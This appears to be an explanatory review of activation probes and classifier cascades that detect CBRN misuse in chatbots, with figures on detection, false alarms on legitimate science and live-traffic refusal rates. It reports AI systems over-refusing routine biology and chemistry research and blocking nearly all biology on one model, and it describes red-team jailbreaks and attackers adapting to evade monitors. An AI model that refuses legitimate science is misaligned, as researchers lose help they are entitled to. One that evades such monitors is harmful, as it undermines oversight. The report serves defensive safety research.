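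The choice of attacks may also affect the results. In Anthropic's earlier red-teaming, external classifiers guarded the model, so attackers had reason to look for attacks that those classifiers would miss, but no reason to try to evade a probe. If the stored attacks came from that work, tests on them would overstate how much a probe adds to an external classifier once attackers have adapted to the probe.

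This can't be the whole explanation, because McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit on conversations that were mostly not written to defeat a monitor. Their probe improved when a small fine-tuned model also assessed its most uncertain cases, even though that model was weaker than the probe. But when they used the 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead, the combination only roughly matched that model's performance, though with much less computation.

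Because the probe and the classifier complement each other, combining them in a cascade also saves compute. Cunningham and colleagues used the probe to choose which exchanges to pass to the Haiku-based classifier, then averaged the two scores for those exchanges. They got better detection than with the classifier alone, using a hundredth of the compute. Since the classifier accounts for nearly all the compute, it must have run on only about 1% of exchanges. Anthropic's production cascade is more cautious and passes on 5.5%.

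### The same attacks on open models

He and colleagues reused the 7,000 attacks and added 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. They trained probes on three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2). The red-teamers had attacked Claude, so these models were processing another model's conversations, and their activations may differ somewhat from those of a model writing its own answers.

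The table gives the log-space AUROC of two methods. Guessing scores about 2% on this scale, compared with 50% on ordinary AUROC. The rolling attention probe, from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), learns which tokens in each window to weight most heavily.

| Probe | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K pooling with variance penalty | 96.00% | 94.07% | 95.24% |
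| Rolling attention | 93.41% | 93.19% | 97.22% |

The softmax-weighted probe from Constitutional Classifiers++ scored 86.66% on Qwen3 and 94.18% on Gemma 2. He and colleagues' changes gained more than seven points over this probe on Qwen3 and about one point on Gemma 2. No method was best on all three models. Small differences also mean little, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% amounts to 11 of the 11,000 harmless conversations.

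In the study's best-known result, He and colleagues report that their method improves the true-positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong streaming baselines, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the gain is relative, it is smaller than 35.55 percentage points. If a baseline caught 40% of harmful exchanges (an invented figure), the new method would catch about 54%, not 76%.

Even this reading is uncertain, because the 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC reported alongside it is a difference in percentage points, from 65.35% to 82.15% on Llama 3.1. Those scores average the red-team set with a harder set of biology conversations, where the new method helps most. Plain AUROC on the same data rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%.

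He and colleagues also compared the probe with language models they had fine-tuned as classifiers. On Llama 3.1, the classifier scored 82.40% across the two biology sets and the probe scored 82.15%. In chemistry, the probe scored 76.33% and the classifier 66.39%. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, the classifier scored 74.00% and the probe 66.50%. He and colleagues attribute streaming probes' weaker performance there to a vaguer definition of harm and to shorter conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000.

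The probe's lead in chemistry may be due as much to weaknesses in the classifier's training as to the probe's own strength. The classifiers made one pass through their training data, while the chemistry probes could make up to 20. Adjusting all of a model's weights also produced a worse classifier than training a small set of added ones, which suggests that the fine-tuning could have been better. Anthropic's Haiku-based classifier, which had gone through several rounds of development, slightly outperformed the probe.

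### Activations, model size and language

In chemistry, probe performance depended more on which part of the layer supplied the activations than on the training objective. Probes on MLP outputs scored higher than probes on the residual stream by 12 points of log-space AUROC on Llama 3.1, 6.6 on Qwen3 and 10.9 on Gemma 2. Replacing the softmax-weighted objective with top-K pooling and the variance penalty added less than three points on each model.

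The differences were smaller in biology, where the best choice beat the residual stream by 1.5 to 3.6 points. In their abstract, He and colleagues claim that attention or MLP outputs consistently outperform the residual stream, but this holds only for the better of the two. On Llama 3.1, attention outputs scored 1.5 points above the residual stream, but MLP outputs scored about two points below it. The team also chose which outputs to use based on results like these, apparently from the same test sets, which may have slightly inflated the final scores.

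Larger models seem somewhat easier to probe. On the chemistry sets, the score rose from 76.22% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 78.99% for the 14-billion version and 80.48% for the 32-billion version. The model family matters at least as much, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 81.68%, higher than the 32-billion Qwen3.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) found a similar though uneven trend for spam, with probes on larger Qwen3 models often needing fewer examples of spam to learn to detect it. The same trend would be useful for detecting weapons misuse, where real examples are scarce, but it may not hold there because spam is a much simpler concept.

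The chemistry scores are fairly rough. Each is a plain average over seven test sets, the smallest of which has only 50 harmless questions. One false alarm in that set gives a false-positive rate of 2%. Rates below 2% take up about two thirds of the logarithmic axis, so most of that set's score depends on the single harmless question with the highest probe output.

To test probes across languages, He and colleagues split the red-team and WildChat data into English and non-English conversations, then trained one probe on English alone and another on an equal amount of mixed-language data. On non-English conversations, the English-only probe had an AUROC of 99.66% and the mixed-language probe had 99.74%. McKenzie and colleagues also found little loss when they trained on one of English, French, German and Hindi and tested on the others, though only with synthetic conversations about high-stakes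 situations.

A probe can therefore recognise harmful requests in languages missing from its training data, probably because the language model represents similar meanings in similar ways across languages. It is less clear how well this works at a strict threshold, because He and colleagues used plain AUROC for this test, which is a poor guide to performance at false-positive rates of 0.1%. Even the small gap between 99.66% and 99.74% means that the English-only probe ranked a pair of conversations wrongly about 30% more often. The non-English score also pools many conversations, so it could hide poor results in a language that the model handles badly.

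### What the stored attacks leave out

The 7,000 exchanges amount to fewer than 7,000 independent tests, because Anthropic's red-teaming programmes gave participants eight target questions at a time and attackers tend to try many variations of one idea. The test also measures only how well a detector handles new examples of known methods. A determined attacker would look for a method that works against the detector in use.

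Many of the attacks probably also look strange, since red-teamers were trying to get round safeguards. A detector could do well partly by recognising the style of a jailbreak. A trained biologist with bad intentions might instead ask a series of plain technical questions, and the red-team data is little evidence of whether a probe would detect them.

The harmless examples also make the task easier. They come from WildChat, which consists mostly of everyday conversations that have little in common with an attempt to extract weapons information. In He and colleagues' tests, a probe that averages over the whole exchange slightly outscored their own method on the red-team set with Qwen3 and Gemma 2. On biology conversations, the same probe scored only 26% with Gemma 2. Averaging over thousands of tokens may be enough to distinguish a jailbreak from an everyday conversation, but not a harmful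 discussion of viruses from a harmless one.

This also affects the comparison between detectors. Cunningham and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on WildChat. At those thresholds, the probe did well at detecting attacks but flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

Finally, language models graded the answers. If the grading model doesn't recognize a disguised answer as dangerous, the exchange does not count as a successful attack. Missing the same answer then doesn't count against the detector, which makes it look better than it is. The rubric may also have counted some attacks as successful when they produced detailed instructions that would not work, because it measures only how much of an unguarded model's answer the attacker obtained.

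McKenzie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels and found substantial agreement. A similar check for weapons questions would need specialists who could recognise a workable procedure.

### The gap in radiological and nuclear evidence

None of these four studies reports a separate result for radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues covers only biological weapons, He and colleagues cover biology and chemistry, and McKenzie and colleagues did not study weapons. The attacks in Constitutional Classifiers++ concern CBRN questions, but the 1.4% figure combines all the categories. A probe could miss a much larger share of nuclear questions than of biological ones without changing the combined figure much, particularly if there were few nuclear questions.

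The nearest evidence comes from a different classifier, which Anthropic developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile. Anthropic does not describe it as an activation probe. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the agency spent a year red-teaming and drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on synthetic prompts. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

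Those figures imply that about three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, because the classifier's only errors were misses, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If there were only slightly more, about 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true false-positive rate could be nearly 4%, about 40 times the rate at which Cunningham and colleagues compared their detectors. Anthropic and the NNSA also refined the classifier over several rounds of such testing, which may have fitted it to the kind of prompt they used. In live use, it did raise some false alarms.

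Secrecy may explain part of the gap. Much of the information needed to tell a dangerous nuclear question from a harmless one is classified, and the NNSA had to produce a version of its list that it could share with Anthropic. University researchers would have trouble writing or labelling realistic examples without similar help. Neither Anthropic's account of this classifier nor any of the four probe studies gives a detection rate for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

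## Tests with legitimate science: the dual-use problem

A probe could do well on most of the stored attacks just by recognising that a conversation is about weapons or the science behind them. But a probe that relied on the subject alone would often wrongly flag a scientist's conversations.

The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, although Cunningham and colleagues do not give a number. Every detector refused the same share of WildChat, so the probe did not raise more false alarms in general, but a larger share of its false alarms were on scientific requests.

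A low overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate on legitimate science. Suppose that 2% of a service's harmless conversations are about biology or chemistry (an invented figure). A detector with an overall false-positive rate of 0.1% could be flagging 5% of those conversations and no other harmless ones. A chemist who has 20 such conversations a day would then be flagged about once a day, while most other users would never be flagged.

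### Harmless biology and chemistry

He and colleagues tested their probes on Bio-Conv, an in-house collection of conversations about biology, some of which break the rules on weapons. On Llama 3.1, their improved probe, which uses top-K pooling, had a log-space AUROC of 68.29% on Bio-Conv, compared with 96.00% on the red-team attacks and WildChat conversations. Averaged over the score's logarithmic axis, the probe misses almost a third of harmful conversations on Bio-Conv and 4% on the easier set.

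Other probes did much worse. The rolling attention probe did nearly as well on the easier set but scored 19.58% on Bio-Conv. The softmax-weighted probe from Constitutional Classifiers++ scored about 35% on Bio-Conv with Qwen3 and 47% with Gemma 2, as implied by the published averages. Changes by He and colleagues raised these scores to 66.88% and 73.99% with the same training data. Much of the confusion between biology and harm therefore seems to come from how developers train the probe, rather than from a lack of information in the activations.

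The drop on Bio-Conv may come from missed harm as well as false alarms, because the harmful conversations also differ from those in the red-team set. The team trained these probes on disguised attacks like those in the red-team set. If the harmful conversations in Bio-Conv are plainer, the probes may miss some of them.

The chemistry tests avoid this problem because He and colleagues compared the same 895 harmful examples with seven sets of harmless ones. The table gives the log-space AUROC of their improved probe.

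| Harmless set | Examples | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School and college science exams (MMLU) | 626 | 99.87% | 99.94% | 97.90% |
| Questions across the branches of chemistry (ChemPile) | 685 | 94.45% | 90.51% | 87.67% |
| Everyday conversations on other subjects (WildChat) | 974 | 87.63% | 86.84% | 89.14% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 546 | 81.19% | 72.29% | 74.42% |
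| Chemistry reasoning problems (Ether0) | 325 | 78.30% | 67.33% | 71.61% |
| Everyday conversations about chemistry (WildChat) | 895 | 68.00% | 69.92% | 76.82% |
| Generating molecules from descriptions (SmolInstruct) | 50 | 62.33% | 46.68% | 49.40% |

The two WildChat sets give the clearest comparison, because both contain messages that ordinary people typed to a chatbot. The score is 12 to 20 points lower on the chemistry set, depending on the model, so chemistry as a subject makes the probe more likely to flag a message.

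But the probe detects more than chemistry. It separates harmful requests from science exam questions almost perfectly, and more easily than from everyday conversations about other subjects. An exam question can be full of chemical vocabulary, but its purpose is to test knowledge, not to get help making something. The probe probably responds to the form of a request as well as its subject, which is closer to what a safeguard needs. Because the probe separates them so easily, exam questions are a poor test of false alarms, though they are easy for researchers to collect.

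These sets are probably easier to classify than a professional chemist's real questions. To build the everyday chemistry set, He and colleagues searched WildChat for more than 80 terms such as "titration" and "aldehyde", had Claude Sonnet confirm that each message was harmless, and then checked the results by hand. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it tends to remove the borderline questions a toxicologist might ask at work.

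### Alarming words in innocent prompts

He and colleagues also tested how the probes react to single words. They combined about 64 terms from the constitution, including the names of dangerous agents and toxins, with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues, typo corrections, translations and geography questions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a prompt for each of the roughly 770 combinations. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated each prompt from 1 to 5 for suspiciousness, and the researchers kept only the 448 with the lowest rating. Haiku rated the rest, about two fifths, as at least slightly suspicious, even though they were written to be innocent.

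Every probe had a lower AUROC on these prompts than on the general biology tests. The improved probe beat the softmax-weighted one by 1.53 points on Llama 3.1 and 2.66 on Qwen3. The team also fine-tuned a language model as a classifier, and its AUROC fell about as much as the probes' did, so a detector that reads the text can learn the same shortcut. The results are plain AUROCs, which do not measure how many of the 448 prompts a system would block at a strict threshold.

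Some cases suggest the limits of the improvement. The improved probe correctly passed a discussion of how laboratory robots can apply bacterial suspensions consistently, while other probes wrongly flagged it because of its terminology. But most probes wrongly flagged two exchanges in which users wanted advice on progressing in *Plague Inc.*, a computer game in which the player tries to spread a disease.

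Top-K pooling can help when one alarming word appears in an otherwise ordinary message. But in a conversation about the game *Plague Inc.*, alarming content may run through the whole exchange. Even the request resembles a harmful one, because the player wants to infect more people, and it is harmless only because those people are simulated.

Long professional discussions cause similar problems. He and colleagues acknowledge that their probe still does worse on expert conversations full of technical terms, because sustained technical talk can produce activations like those of malicious planning. They suggest a detector that interprets each passage in the context of the whole discussion. This is difficult in streaming detection, where each passage must be classified before the rest of the discussion has been written.

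### Same topic, different request

Tests with matched pairs control for the subject directly, because each pair contains a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic and in similar wording. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes on 450 such pairs. The paper describes what the right decision depends on as

$$H = h(T, I, C)$$

*H* is the correct label, harmful or harmless. *T* is the text of the request, *I* is the intent behind it, and *C* is the context, which includes the user's role, authorization and target. The formula states only that the label can depend on all three. For example, an analyst investigating an attack and a criminal preparing one may ask about the same malicious program in the same technical vocabulary, but they should get different answers. A probe has access only to the text, so it can use what the text reveals about intent and context but can't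 verify it.

Schwarz trained a probe for each of five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training data for each was 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, and 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. For every request, Schwarz recorded the highest value that each activation at one layer reached over the first 64 tokens, which gives a single list of numbers *z*(*x*). The probe is the direction from the average harmless list to the average harmful one:

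$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harm}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harm}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}, \qquad s(x)=v\cdot z(x)$$

$\mu_{\text{harm}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ are the two averages, and *s*(*x*) is the score. Schwarz set each threshold so that the probe flagged 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests, then kept it unchanged for all further tests.

One of these was a broad test with 320 more AdvBench requests and 250 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The main matched test had 70 pairs.

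| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Flagged, of 70 harmful | Flagged, of 70 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8% | 70.1% | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.6% | 75.1% | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 81.2% | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 99.7% | 81.8% | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 99.9% | 86.0% | 66 | 48 |

The probes caught nearly all the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests paired with them. At the same thresholds, they flagged at most three of the 250 XSTest prompts, so a developer who checked for false alarms only with XSTest would have missed the problem.

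The probes scored the harmful request higher than the harmless one in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. But the topic also affects both scores in a pair. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 3 and 1 in one pair, and 9 and 7 in another pair on a more alarming topic. The harmful request scores two points higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 3 also blocks the harmless one at 7.

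A better threshold doesn't fully solve this. Schwarz repeatedly chose the best threshold on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still between 22.9% and 32.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schwarz had set criteria in advance for an "entanglement wall", including a loss of more than ten AUROC points and an average error above 20% after resetting the threshold. Three of the five probes met all the criteria. The probes for the two Qwen models had similar losses, but the results were not precise enough to rule out smaller ones. On three further sets of 120, 217 and 43 pairs, AUROC fell by 16.5 to 34.4 points, and the probes blocked 47% to 100% of the harmless requests at their original thresholds.

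Schwarz trained a much cruder detector, which used no language model, on the words and two-word phrases in the same 200 requests. It had an AUROC of 97.6% on the broad test and 53.5% on the matched pairs, barely better than guessing. This helps to explain the high scores on the broad test, because a detector can evidently do very well there without recognising what the user is asking for. Schwarz also cites a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues found that simple classifiers based on short word sequences were competitive with probes.

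### How far the result applies to weapons probes

It is unclear how many of the 450 pairs, if any, concern CBRN weapons. Schwarz withholds the requests because some contain sensitive instructions, and does not name their ten categories. The paper's example is about malware. The results are therefore evidence about activation probes in general, and the error rates could be higher or lower for biology, chemistry or nuclear physics.

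Schwarz's probes also differ from Anthropic's in ways that probably make them worse. Their only harmless training examples are everyday instructions, so they can succeed in training by recognising dangerous subjects, without learning a finer distinction. Anthropic trains on far more data, including legitimate science. Its probe also combines all the layers and reads the model's answer, while Schwarz's probes use one layer and the first 64 tokens of the request.

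How the probe is fitted makes a large difference, even with the same 200 training examples. Schwarz also tried logistic regression, which is closer to how Anthropic trains its probe, and two kinds of nonlinear classifier. With thresholds set by the same rule, these probes flagged 0% to 21% of the harmless requests in the 70 pairs, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. The best balance came from logistic regression on Mistral Small, which caught 47 of the 70 harmful requests and wrongly flagged five harmless ones. The false-positive rates of 69% to 99% therefore come from one simple type of probe with one rule for setting the threshold, but none of the alternatives combined good detection with few false alarms.

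Reading the answer might help, but the paper has only a weak test of this. On three models, Schwarz compared activations from the start of the answer with stored harmful and harmless examples. This detector caught 90% to 99% of the harmful requests, but also flagged 46% to 74% of the harmless requests paired with them and more than 60% of the XSTest prompts. It used at most about the first 20 tokens of each answer, before most of the content had appeared.

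The paper is a preprint by a single author, who wrote the criteria for the pairs and reviewed the labels alone. Schwarz also had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, label all 900 requests without access to the original labels. Its labels matched the originals on 94.2% of requests, and leaving out the disputed pairs hardly changed the results. When given both requests in a pair, the model rated their form as similar only 72.1% of the time, so the matching is looser than intended. This probably doesn't explain the low scores, since extra differences within a pair would usually make the two requests easier to tell apart.

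### What better training recovers

The probes in Schwarz may have failed because they had not been trained to make the distinction. Schwarz tested this on three of the models by training classifiers on the matched pairs. On held-out pairs, these classifiers had AUROCs of 98.0% to 99.5% and average errors of 3.6% to 11.4%. On the sets with 120 and 217 pairs, their AUROCs were 93.0% to 98.2%. Logistic regression did about as well as the nonlinear classifiers, so a weighted sum of the activations can separate the pairs.

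It is less certain that the classifiers learned to recognise harmful requests. Schwarz trained a classifier on the same pairs using only words and two-word phrases, and it reached 95.5%. Adding predictions from the activations to those of a text-only classifier did not measurably improve the results. Language models drafted the pairs, and the harmless versions may share phrasing, such as a mention of an audit or a training course. A classifier that had learned this phrasing would be of little use on requests from a real toxicologist. The test is also too small to measure performance at strict thresholds, because a single false alarm among 70 harmless requests is already a false-positive rate of 1.4%.

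Broader training data helps even without matched pairs. Schwarz collected 4,082 requests in 43 categories and used most of them to fit two types of probe that also account for how the activations vary together. On the requests used to set the thresholds, these probes caught 565 of 595 harmful requests and flagged one of 479 harmless ones. On the 70 matched pairs, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets, they flagged only 5% to 14% of the harmless requests but caught as few as 56% of the harmful ones.

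This is a large improvement on the original probes, although the false-positive rate still rose at least twentyfold between the first test and the matched pairs. The results may be slightly too favorable, because Schwarz chose these two methods after seeing that they ranked the matched requests well.

In chemistry, the training data closest to matched pairs comes from He and colleagues, who paired harmful requests with legitimate ones. Their probe still scored only 68% to 77% on everyday conversations about chemistry. This suggests that synthetic pairs on the right subject aren't enough, at least when the harmless examples don't closely resemble real use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest generating synthetic data specifically to teach classifiers the intended boundary.

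A language model can sometimes make the distinction that its probe misses. Schwarz showed Qwen 2.5 32B both requests from 151 pairs and asked which would be more harmful if fulfilled. The model chose correctly 97.7% of the time, while the probe on its activations gave the harmful request the higher score in 87.4% of the pairs. This supports using a cascade, though the comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage because a real monitor sees only one request at a time.

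The language model in a cascade can also misjudge context. Schwarz cites a 2026 study of regulatory compliance in which Sadhu and colleagues gave detectors a rule and a scenario to judge by it. Both activation probes and separate guard models often recognised the general signs of a violation but failed to apply the rule to the scenario.

### Refusals by complete AI systems

Over-refusal in biology is not unique to probes. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model work with files and tools. These systems refused a significant share of routine research tasks and missed many of the threats concealed in other tasks.

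Wintermute and colleagues attribute this partly to refusals based on a request's wording instead of its biology. A system may refuse a task because it contains a flagged keyword, but miss a hazard in a protein structure file. The researchers expect screening to move from checking words towards using AI agents that reason about the biology.

A probe might have the same blind spot, because it can detect only what affects the activations in a consistent way. If the model processes a protein file without inferring the protein's function, the probe may have nothing to detect.

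These results are for whole systems, where a refusal can come from the model's own training or from a separate safeguard. They do not show how many refusals, if any, came from a probe.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues argue in *RefusalBench* (2026) that refusal rates give a misleading ranking of leading models on biological research prompts. For example, two models could each refuse 10 of 100 prompts, with one refusing the ten most dangerous and the other refusing ten harmless ones. A useful benchmark therefore needs to include both harmful and legitimate requests, as *BioSecBench-Refusal* does.

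Developers also disagree about where the boundary should be. *BioTIER* (2026), another biology benchmark, describes two common approaches: refusing broad categories of biological content, or allowing more and risking giving out information that is highly relevant to misuse. Wintermute and colleagues think a practical benchmark can't prescribe a single correct pattern of refusals. If so, some apparent false alarms reflect disagreements about policy. A probe trained under a strict policy will block questions that another developer would want answered, even if it has learned its task perfectly.

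### When only the asker differs

False alarms on science can have quite different causes, depending on what the detector fails to tell apart:

| | What the detector has to establish | Where it could find the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | What the conversation is about | In the text |
| Request | What the user wants the model to do | Usually in the text |
| Intent | What the user plans to do with the answer | Sometimes in the text |
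| Authorization | Whether the user is entitled to this help | In records outside the conversation |

Some requests are harmless despite an alarming topic, such as a crossword clue that names a toxin, many exam questions, and a novelist's invented diseases. An attentive person could tell from the text that these are harmless, so a better probe could in principle do so too.

Schwarz's pairs also belong here, although the formula includes intent and authorization. The two requests in each pair differ in their text, and the labels describe what each text asks for, not a hidden purpose or the user's real authority. The "wall" is therefore a difficulty in recognising harmful requests, and the improvement after further training suggests that much of this difficulty is avoidable.

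If a vaccine researcher and an impostor have identical conversations, the probe has to treat both users alike, and training cannot change that.

Suppose there are 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless exchanges about biology, and 20 of the harmful ones are word for word the same as 200 of the harmless ones. A perfect text classifier could catch the other 80 harmful exchanges without any false positives. To catch the last 20, it would also have to block the 200 legitimate exchanges, which would raise the false-positive rate from zero to 2%. Neither a better probe nor a larger external classifier could avoid this if it saw only the conversation.

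None of the tests in this section measures how common such cases are. To measure this, researchers would need to know what people intended when they asked a question, and synthetic requests have no real person behind them. Researchers therefore cannot say how much of the remaining error on Bio-Conv or everyday chemistry better training could remove. Most of the error on the chemistry sets is probably avoidable, since people assigned or checked the labels in at least those sets.

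Users can explain who they are, which will change the activations, but an impostor can type the same explanation. The training data used by He and colleagues contains appeals to authority in both harmful and harmless requests, so their probe should learn to give such claims little weight. This makes the probe harder to evade, but an honest toxicologist also gains little by mentioning the job.

Schwarz recommends basing decisions on authenticated evidence of a user's role and authorization, which vetted-access programmes are meant to provide. On this view, a high probe score alone should not override trusted information about the user, and the other controls should stay on even when the score is low.

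## False alarms measured on live traffic

Test sets only approximate what people ask a chatbot, so a developer has to run a safeguard on real traffic to find out how often it will interrupt users. Cunningham and colleagues did this with their production cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In this shadow deployment, the system recorded which answers it would have stopped but let them all through. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, which cleared more than 99% of it, so the cascade as a whole flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal.

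The rate might change a little once the system starts blocking. Someone whose answer is blocked may reword the question and try again, which can produce more flags. Users have no reason to do this during a shadow deployment, because nothing is blocked. The source of the 0.05% is also not entirely clear. Cunningham and colleagues write in an appendix that their refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, which is hard to reconcile with a month-long run that refused nothing.

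### Comparison with earlier systems

Cunningham and colleagues give live-traffic rates for four systems, and the newest does not have the lowest:

| System | Share of live traffic refused | Compute, relative to the oldest design |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 0.073% | 100% |
| One external classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8% |
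| Cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic made all these measurements itself, on traffic that outsiders cannot inspect.

The cascade with a probe refuses 14 more exchanges per 100,000 than the cascade without one, but it uses about an eighth of the compute, and red-teamers found fewer serious weaknesses in it per attempt. Cunningham and colleagues call its refusal rate acceptable and claim that this system has the best overall trade-off, though not the fewest refusals.

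The increase is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate were 0.05%, a sample of a million exchanges would usually show a rate between 0.046% and 0.054%, and a month of Claude traffic is presumably much larger. The probe may be the cause, since it flags harmless science more often than the external classifiers do and supplies slightly more than half of the final score.

The designs may also have been measured on different traffic. In red-teaming, the oldest design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the newest guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. If each design's live-traffic rate comes from the model it guarded in red-teaming, the rates come from different users asking different questions.

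For the two oldest systems, the team chose thresholds at which each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a dataset of public conversations. At the same thresholds, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's live traffic, so their false-alarm rates there differed by a factor of almost two.

### The older figure of 0.38%

Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers, a difference Anthropic announced as an 87% drop. The comparison is rough because the 0.38% represents only about 19 conversations, from a random sample of 5,000 on Claude.ai (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 0.55%.

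The older figure also differs in that it measures the increase in refusals when classifiers were added to a model that already refused some requests by itself. Those classifiers covered only chemical weapons, while the newer system covers all CBRN weapons. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, whereas Cunningham and colleagues count queries. A conversation with ten questions gives a classifier ten chances to raise a false alarm, so a rate per conversation will tend to be higher than a rate per query.

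The 0.073% in the table is a better baseline because it comes from Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, trained on rules for all CBRN weapons. The new system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that.

Earlier versions refused far more. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to red-teamers would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, because they had tuned it for robustness and paid little attention to false alarms. An improved version with rules for CBRN weapons refused about 1.74%. Most of the reduction in false alarms therefore came before anyone added a probe, from better training data, explicit rules about harmless content and recalibrated thresholds.

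### What a flag rate leaves unknown

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues define it only as the proportion of queries refused, which would include any harmful ones. The two rates are related as follows:

$$F = \pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

*F* is the flag rate, π is the share of traffic that is harmful, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Anthropic measured *F*, but nobody knows π, because knowing it would require the correct label for every exchange, including those that no detector flagged.

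Confusing the flag rate with the false-positive rate does little harm here, because the false-positive rate cannot be higher than the flag rate as long as the system flags harmful exchanges more readily than harmless ones. The false-positive rate is therefore at most about 0.05%, averaged over all harmless traffic. It is still unknown how many of the flags are correct.

At the measured rates, a million exchanges produce 55,000 escalations and 500 flags. If 10 of the million are harmful and the system catches 9 of them, as in the earlier example, then 491 of the 500 flags are false alarms and only 1.8% are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of harmful traffic, still assuming that the system catches 90% of it.

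| Harmful exchanges per million (assumed) | Caught | Share of the 500 flags that are correct | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.18% | 0.050% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.8% | 0.049% |
| 100 | 90 | 18% | 0.041% |
| 500 | 450 | 90% | 0.005% |

The same published flag rate could come from a system whose flags are almost always wrong or from one whose flags are usually right. The first three rows seem more plausible than the last because serious attempts are probably rare.

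A system can narrow the search a great deal even if most of its flags are wrong. If 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, a randomly chosen exchange has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. If the probe escalates no harmful exchanges other than the nine that the system catches, the chance is about 1 in 6,100 among escalated exchanges and 1 in 56 among flagged ones. A flagged exchange is then about 1,800 times as likely to be harmful as a randomly chosen one.

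The cascade with a probe flags about 140 more exchanges per million than the other cascade. If only 10 exchanges per million are harmful and the traffic is otherwise similar, at least 130 of those extra flags must be false alarms.

Anthropic could estimate the share of flags that are correct by having specialists review a sample of flagged exchanges. The specialists would disagree about some and could not always tell from the text what the user intended, but a few hundred cases would distinguish 2% from 90%. Estimating how many harmful exchanges the system misses is much harder. In the example with 10 harmful exchanges, reviewers would have to read nearly a million unflagged exchanges to find the one it missed. Cunningham and colleagues report neither estimate for live traffic.

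### When one group gets most of the flags

Even if a system flags only 0.05% of all exchanges, it can flag a much higher share of scientists' exchanges. At that rate, a million exchanges would produce 500 flags. If biology made up 1% of those exchanges and received every flag (both figures are invented, and the second is an extreme case), the system would block 5% of the 10,000 biology exchanges. If biology received half of the flags, the system would block 2.5%.

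Sharma and colleagues measured this kind of concentration for the first Constitutional Classifiers, using 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38% increase on general traffic. A few of those blocks may have been justified, because the prompt used to select the conversations screened only for chemistry, not for harmlessness.

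The classifiers wrongly flagged difficult questions much more often. They flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26.05% of those in the graduate-level GPQA. For He and colleagues' probes, GPQA was also much harder to separate from harmful requests than MMLU, so the pattern is not limited to one type of detector.

Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, and concluded that the problem was mostly a lack of capability. This finding is less helpful for linear probes, because a probe's size depends on the model it reads and a developer can't enlarge it separately. The developer has to hope that a more capable model's activations will distinguish advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry more clearly.

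### Over-blocking on Claude Fable 5

The largest known effect on scientists came when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. When a request to Fable is flagged, a less capable Opus model usually answers instead. Developers who use the API get a refusal unless they have set up this fallback themselves.

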